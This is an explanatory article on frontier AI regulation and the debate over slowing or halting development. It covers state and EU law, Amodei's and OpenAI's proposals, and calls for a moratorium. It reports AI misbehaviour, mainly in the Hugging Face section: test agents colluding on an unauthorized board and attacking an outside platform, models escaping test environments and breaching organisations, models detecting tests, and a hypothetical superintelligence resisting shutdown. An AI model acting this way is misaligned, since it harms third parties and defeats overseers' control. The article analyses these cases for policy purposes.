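# Regulatory guardrails for frontier AI: the case for and against slowing deployment under competitive pressure

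## What frontier AI guardrails are, and which rules are in force

Frontier AI guardrails are binding rules on how developers build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company's voluntary commitments are not guardrails, however strictly worded, because they are not legally binding. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted some guardrails, but the United States has no federal statute on the subject.

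People who support rules for frontier AI disagree about whether those rules should slow development. Some want the law to hold the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety research can match, which they call pacing. Others want governments to halt the most powerful systems outright, and a third camp wants light rules because it thinks delay does more harm than good. A company that holds a model back may lose customers to one that does not, and governments have the same worry about falling behind each other. Supporters of a law to slow development say this competition makes one necessary, since no company can slow down alone without taking that risk. Opponents answer that an American law would not bind laboratories in China.

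### From training run to public release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Because that standard keeps changing, a statute needs a fixed threshold that developers can identify before they start work. The three American state laws base theirs on computing power, covering models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Under the Californian law, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total along with the original run, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). A second threshold, annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, defines the "large frontier developers", who carry most of the duties.

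Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but models trained with more of it are not always more dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may some day pose catastrophic risks too. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

Rules can apply to a model during training, internal deployment or public release. In training, the developer runs data through a network for weeks or months and adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights. The law could require registration or a licence before a training run begins, or cap the run's size. During internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, help build the next model. A rule at this stage could limit what the model may do in-house or how soon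 staff may start using it. At public release, the developer sells access over the internet or, with an open-weight model, publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The law can require documents, tests or permission at this stage. It can also intervene after release, but a company that can switch off a hosted model cannot recall weights that others have copied.

The statutes mostly use the term "deployment," which means release. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. A company that spends six months using a new model in-house to build its successor has not deployed the new model under this definition. A rule that delays release by a month may therefore not slow frontier development at all. It protects the public from that model for a month, while the research the model speeds up continues.

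### The measures, from lightest to heaviest

Publishing a safety plan takes a developer almost no time. The company writes down which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them, then puts the document on its website. Any delay comes from commitments the company wrote into the plan.

Incident reports don't delay releases either, because they come after something has gone wrong. They give the authorities a record and perhaps grounds for a stronger measure next time. A law could require an independent auditor's approval before every release, but the only audit duty now in law is annual, and no launch has to wait for it.

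Government testing before release is the lightest measure that builds in a delay, and the usual figure is now 30 days. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days for testing. A bill now before Congress would make a 30-day review compulsory, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The time a developer loses depends on when the review period starts, and may be very short if officials can test while the company is still running its own checks.

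A waiting period, which applies at a different stage, bars a developer for a fixed time from using a new frontier model to develop its successor. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Customers could use the model in the meantime. The rule would delay the developer's research by at most the length of the period, and by less if the previous model is nearly as good at research. None of the laws described below includes a waiting period.

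Capability thresholds tie a developer's duties to what a model can do, for instance whether it can give expert help with a biological weapon or break into a network unaided. If a model crosses the threshold, work or release stops until the required safeguards exist, which might take a week or several years. Whoever sets the threshold and runs the test therefore controls the delay. Under the state laws the developer does both, since they require a large developer to describe thresholds it chooses itself.

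The strictest guardrail is a moratorium, which halts training or release above some threshold for a set term or until some condition is met. The delay lasts the whole term, and if the condition is open-ended, nobody can say in advance how long that will be. No rule in force in the table below imposes a moratorium.

### The law in early December 2026

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Can it hold up a release? |
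|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500M revenue | Safety framework, release report, incident reports within 15 days | $1M per violation | 1 Jan 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same lines | Much the same, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | $1M, then $3M | 1 Jan 2027 | Only until the developer registers |
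| Illinois SB 315 | Same lines | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1M, then $3M | 1 Jan 2027; framework and audits 1 Jan 2028 | Only until the developer registers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place models on the EU market; heavier duties for "systemic risk" | Documentation, risk assessment, testing, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M | Duties 2 Aug 2025; enforcement 2 Aug 2026 | Yes, at the Commission's request |
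| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days' government access | None | Framework due 1 Aug 2026 | Only if the developer agrees |

Most of these rules require disclosure. Outside the European row, the binding duties are to publish, report, register or let an auditor in, and two of the state laws do not take effect until January. Congress had passed none of the pending frontier bills by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described one sponsor as still reworking hers. But a one-word answer in the table can leave out a lot of statutory language, some of which is stricter than the last column suggests.

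#### The three state laws

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law does not make release depend on their findings. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

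California's law can delay a release in one indirect way. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. If a company has committed in its framework to release no model with a given capability until certain safeguards work, the law turns that voluntary commitment into a legal duty. However, the company can rewrite the framework without anyone's consent, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The civil penalty is also a weak deterrent. It applies only to large developers, each of which took in more than $500 million the year before, so the cap of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

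The duty to report covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of weights that injures nobody is therefore not reportable on its own.

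The framework required by SB 53 must cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the act gives the office no power to stop the use they describe.

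Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but two notable differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to write further rules.

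On paper, New York can also halt frontier AI development and deployment. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The ban includes training, and no other clause in the act covers all three stages so directly. But the statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. It contains no safety case, and the section has no procedure for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that never filed would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its share of the new office's costs and any other penalty under the act. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the disclosure could grow, but turning it into a licence would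 probably take another statute.

Illinois copied the registration rule and added an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, though that somewhat overstates what the audits cover. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency and how good its internal controls are, but does not pass or fail a model. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the first audits are not due until 2028.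 Even so, SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires an outsider to check a company's account of itself.

All three could yet fall to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Trump administration has sought since 2025.

#### The order of 2 June 2026

For a few weeks in the spring, the federal government looked ready to regulate frontier AI more strictly than any state. The National Law Review reported that in May the administration was weighing a rule requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released, and that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had compared the idea to the review of new drugs. But the order President Trump signed on 2 June explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits.

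According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The benchmark sets the capability threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and officials rather than developers decide where that threshold lies. Developers whose models cross it are only invited to give the government early access, under a voluntary framework that Latham & Watkins (2026) noted was due by 1 August.

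In the wording quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public launch. A voluntary scheme can still delay releases if companies feel pressure to join. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the full 30 days.

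#### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to European Commission guidance. These duties have applied since August 2025. The July 2026 amendments mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

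Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that may pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a wide scale, have further duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these as evaluating and adversarially testing the model, assessing and reducing risk, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These further duties apply even to models released under an open licence. Providers can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have. None of these duties requires a provider to get EU approval before launching a model.

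Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it was new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

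The legal text is a little softer than the spokesman's statement. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", *request* that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider carries out the measure under threat of fines, and the Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with it. The Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall carries no such condition, so on its face the Commission could request a model's withdrawal sooner than it could request risk mitigation. A court might read the clause differently.

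The Commission's power is the only entry in the table that could keep a finished model from customers against its developer's wishes, though only in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the duties attach to placing a model on the Union market, so the Commission has much less basis for acting against a system that a company has so far used only in-house.

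The Commission has started with the mildest of its enforcement powers. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some on safety and security and others on copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In October Virkkunen's staff were still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48 pointed out that a request does not prove a violation. Evaluating a frontier model well enough to defend a recall would take a lot of work, and the unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

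## The case for slowing the frontier by law

Outside Europe, the rules now in force leave a frontier developer free to move as fast as it likes, provided it publishes and reports what the law requires. Supporters of pacing want the law to limit the speed itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are growing faster than the work of making them safe.
2. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that do not.
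3. One careless developer can harm people everywhere, however careful the others are.
4. The duty to slow down must therefore bind every frontier developer, and only a law can do that.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and outlined a federal law on 30 November. Employees of AI companies had used the same phrase in July as the title of an open letter. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, almost all the signatories wanted better chatbots, medicine and science, but not superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2027. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He read pacing as not strapping a rocket engine to the car, at least not without a way to turn the engine off. Another commenter said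 they did not know how to do this, or how anyone would measure the speed limit.

### Capabilities and safety work

Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become better at helping to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives some supporting evidence, reporting that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. However, the volume of code is a poor measure of research progress, and the figure comes from the company itself.

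METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since supplied better evidence. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, cites TechCrunch's reporting that Anthropic kept much of the underlying evidence confidential for commercial reasons. Readers therefore can't check much of the finding themselves.

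OpenAI's models' progress on prediction sped up steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The cause matters for the choice of rule, because a limit on using AI for AI research would do little about a speed-up that comes from more computing power.

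The evidence is thinner for the other half of the first premise, that safety work is falling behind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects today's methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well as models get better at detecting when they are being tested. Automation could also help safety researchers. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in performance, against 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Pachocki agrees that AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this will match the possible acceleration in training. These forecasts are informed guesses. Without a good measure of how fast safety research is moving, nobody can say precisely how far behind it is.

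Amodei supports slowing down now but didn't in 2023, when he says there was little to do with the extra time. The models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

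### Why one company cannot do it alone

Amodei called his company's six-week delay to its next training run "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo published the same day, that their company's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Both companies have reasons to make their sacrifices sound large.

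Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, getting other companies to copy them is a poor reason to speed up the field.

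The third premise makes this an argument for law rather than just a complaint about unfair competition. Even if every company but one adopted good practices, the public would still be exposed to the last one, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease would harm people beyond that company's customers. According to Diario TI, Amodei therefore wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

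### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei relies most on an example from OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). They had been taking part in a test of an unreleased model's cyber skills.

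METR published its own account on 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring system worked, rather than stealing the answers.

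Amodei likens the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries, but does not predict, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

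The incident is good evidence for the third premise. A test inside OpenAI harmed an outside company, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to itself until four days after the public disclosure. The incident is weaker evidence for slowing down, because the facts in both reports are also consistent with the view that OpenAI only needed a better-sealed test environment, which it could have built without delaying the training of its next model.

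Amodei responds that the problem was not one company's mistake. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The same failure at so many developers suggests that containment is lagging across the industry, but it doesn't establish that haste made them careless.

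### From three steps to five principles

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan, whose steps need not happen strictly in order. First, frontier companies would let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some of the agreements in the second step are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

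Part 2 expands the second step into an outline for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. Its first principle is risk assessment. California already requires a report when a company releases a frontier model publicly, but Amodei would have companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using one in-house, Diario TI reports. They would also have to report serious incidents.

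Mowshowitz supports this but doubts that anyone can write the requirement so that an unwilling company couldn't game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy, which he takes to be the real one.

Under the second principle, testing and auditing, government agencies or licensed private assessors would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk were unacceptable. The European Commission has little basis for acting on training runs or internal use, and no American authority has the power to block any of the three.

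Embedded evaluators, the third principle, would tell regulators what is happening inside a company between formal tests. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic has already let in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to CyberScoop. Mowshowitz thinks companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees get, because companies also have intellectual property to protect. A statute would have to specify which secrets an evaluator may see, or each company would decide for itself.

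#### The waiting period

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei distinguishes AI that helps human researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor with no human involved. He thinks AI can't yet do the latter but could soon. He proposes a waiting period so that the cycle can't keep getting shorter. He calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

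The wait would apply to any model much more capable than the company's last one. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI. The company could use the new model for safety work immediately.

Other research would continue with the older model during the 60-day wait. If the new model would make that work 25 percent faster, researchers would complete in those 60 days what they could have done in 48, losing 12 days. If it would double their speed, they would lose 30. The rule therefore slows research the most when successive models differ the most, which is also when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

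These losses recur with every generation of models, and faster research early on would have brought later models forward. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the total delay across generations. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how AI research speeds up. But the reason they give for the small effect, that research continues with an AI model only slightly behind the best, holds under most assumptions. By this estimate, the waiting period alone would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

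Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the rule on itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) calls this far shorter than the version Amodei wants in law, and Amodei admits this. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he describes it as an experiment that the company may lengthen. Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal systems could confirm that it is keeping to the rule.

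A legal version would be hard to enforce for at least two reasons. A company could improve a model in small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable" than the last. The exemption for safety work would be hard to police too, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. An embedded evaluator might spot either kind of evasion, which is one reason Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

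#### Thresholds that block training or release

Amodei's last principle is pacing, which he suggested the government could enforce by capping the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking new models that lack adequate safeguards. He is open to both, CyberScoop reports, but prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A cap on computing power would restrict careful and careless developers alike, while a safeguard requirement would let companies proceed once they had done the safety work.

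Under this approach, an agency rather than the developer would set the capability thresholds and the safety improvements needed to pass them. Amodei suggests giving this role to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which would need new legislation. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

The missing values are a serious gap because they determine whether the rule slows anyone down. An agency could set the threshold so high that no model reaches it for years, or it could impose what amounts to a moratorium by demanding safeguards that nobody knows how to build. Blocking training is also hard to time, because the agency can't test whether a model helps with biological weapons until there is a model to test, and by then much of the training may be over. The agency would have to test partly trained models at intervals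 or find some measure that gives warning during training.

#### State law and liability

Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Complying with it would not protect a company from being sued. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone is not enough. Anthropic has not always favored giving states this much freedom. Its own draft bill, which came to light in October, would have overridden state laws, according to Diario TI's account of TechCrunch's reporting.

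### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Amodei wants to slow down until safety work catches up, but Altman and Brockman argue in the OpenAI memo that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their first principle is therefore to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. That limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as people's own capabilities grow. Their second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

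A limit of the first kind might never go away. Solving alignment would largely remove Amodei's reason for pacing, but not Altman and Brockman's. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He expects alignment and monitorability (people's ability to see what a model is doing) to set the pace in the near term.

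#### How perplexity works

OpenAI proposes measuring capability with perplexity and other evaluations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it was not trained on. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The average loss over the whole text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average.

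A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November, along with the abilities that appeared at each level. The losses below come from the Free Press Journal, and the perplexities are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

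| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further new abilities, of unknown kind |

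The case for limiting perplexity depends on that last row. Pachocki points out that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Ordinary safety tests check for dangers someone has already thought of, but a limit on perplexity could stop a developer before an unforeseen danger appears. Developers can also track the loss during training, which would help with the timing problem in Amodei's thresholds. According to Diario TI, Amodei has welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

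Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific monitoring milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

#### What perplexity misses

Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because text has some randomness that no model can predict. Near that lowest score, a small improvement in perplexity may represent a large leap in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would permit larger and larger leaps.

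The last weakness, and the worst for a regulator, is that perplexity misses much of the progress made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning has made models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could stop pretraining at the agreed limit, train the same model to reason and act, and produce something far more dangerous with the same perplexity. OpenAI's answer is to use other evaluations as well, but then the regulator must again decide which abilities to test for.

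Outsiders cannot check the published scores either. They come from text in OpenAI's internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A binding limit would also give a developer close to the limit a reason to choose a harder text and report a worse score, whereas most benchmarks tempt companies to make their models look better than they are. An independent body would need to hold a secret test set and run it on every company's models.

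Altman and Brockman propose no such body. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that their standards would come from agreement among the laboratories, with no specific role for government. Citing The Next Web, the article adds that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They complain of not knowing what rivals are doing, but their agreement would have the same problem, because a company that honours the limit can't tell whether others do too unless somebody can check compliance and punish violations.

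### Would a law have reached the Hugging Face test?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in Congress on 23 July, has support in both parties but is much milder than Amodei's outline. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Duties would depend on what a system can do and would be lightest for companies that only use other firms' AI tools.

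None of the duties that Saxena lists would let an official hold a model back. The bill would make the three states' approach national, with more outside review, and would slow development only through the paperwork it requires. The discussion draft would also preempt state laws on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renewed the preemption. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal under the plan. The plan conflicts with Amodei's demand for a floor unless Congress leaves the states room to go further.

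The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the parts of the package could go to a floor vote together in December. The bill's backers were still reworking the text in November, so the duties may change.

The July attack is a useful test of all these ideas because it began before the model's release and its first victim was a third party. The last column below is a judgment about how each rule would probably apply.

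| Rule or proposal | Main point of control | Can an outsider stop the model? | Would it have applied in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Public release, with some duties on internal risk | No | In part |
| Compulsory 30-day federal review, pending | Before public release | Only during the review | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | The company that trains the model | Not among the duties Saxena lists | Probably, for risk plans and incident reports |
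| Amodei's testing and audit powers | Training, internal use and release | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next | Only for that use | No |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Each agreed level of capability | Undecided | Only if the model had passed a threshold |

An incident like this can easily fall outside the definitions in California's law. The law required OpenAI's framework to cover the risks of internal use, but the duty to report a loss of control did not apply because the attack killed and injured nobody. The clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied, since the agents used an unsanctioned message board and the test was not designed to provoke deception. The state would still have had to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

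The waiting period, the most novel part of Amodei's outline, would have made no difference because the agents were taking a test, not helping to build another model. His principles on risk assessment, outside testing and embedded evaluators are much more relevant to this case. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have asked whether the 1,200 agents were isolated, and a regulator with power over internal use could have required proof of this before the test began.

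However, a law that requires more cyber tests would give capable models more chances to escape from them. The attack started in the kind of cyber evaluation that Amodei wants to make compulsory, so the law would need to set standards for containing the tests as well as for passing them.

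## The case for stopping rather than slowing

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could be enough to make powerful AI safe. People who want development to stop don't believe anyone can promise that. In their view, nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, so going slowly only means building it later. They also think a government could enforce a clear prohibition more easily than a series of thresholds that someone has to judge model by model.

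### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The first widely signed call for a stop asked for little by today's standards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The leading laboratories kept going, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

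Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain their reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that developers don't write a model's goals into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well, but developers still don't know what goals it has learned. In their view, a weak system with odd goals does little harm, but a superintelligent one would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop anyone from switching it off, and its developers would get no second attempt. They conclude that any developer using current methods would lose control of such a system, however careful it was.

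The case for stopping depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models about much stronger ones. Amodei thinks they can learn a lot, because current models misbehave in ways people can study. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to stop applying once a system can overpower its makers, and no experiment on a weaker system can fully settle whether they are right.

A month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports the project, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The 2023 letter had set a minimum length for its pause, whereas the Statement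 would bar work on superintelligence until proponents of the technology had persuaded both scientists and the public.

The MIRI paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several futures, including light regulation similar to today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. It rates the risk of catastrophe as unacceptable in all of them except "Off Switch and Halt", which would require governments to build the capacity to shut down dangerous AI work. A later MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafts terms for such a halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a shorter halt, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes as a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years.

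| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they refused |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
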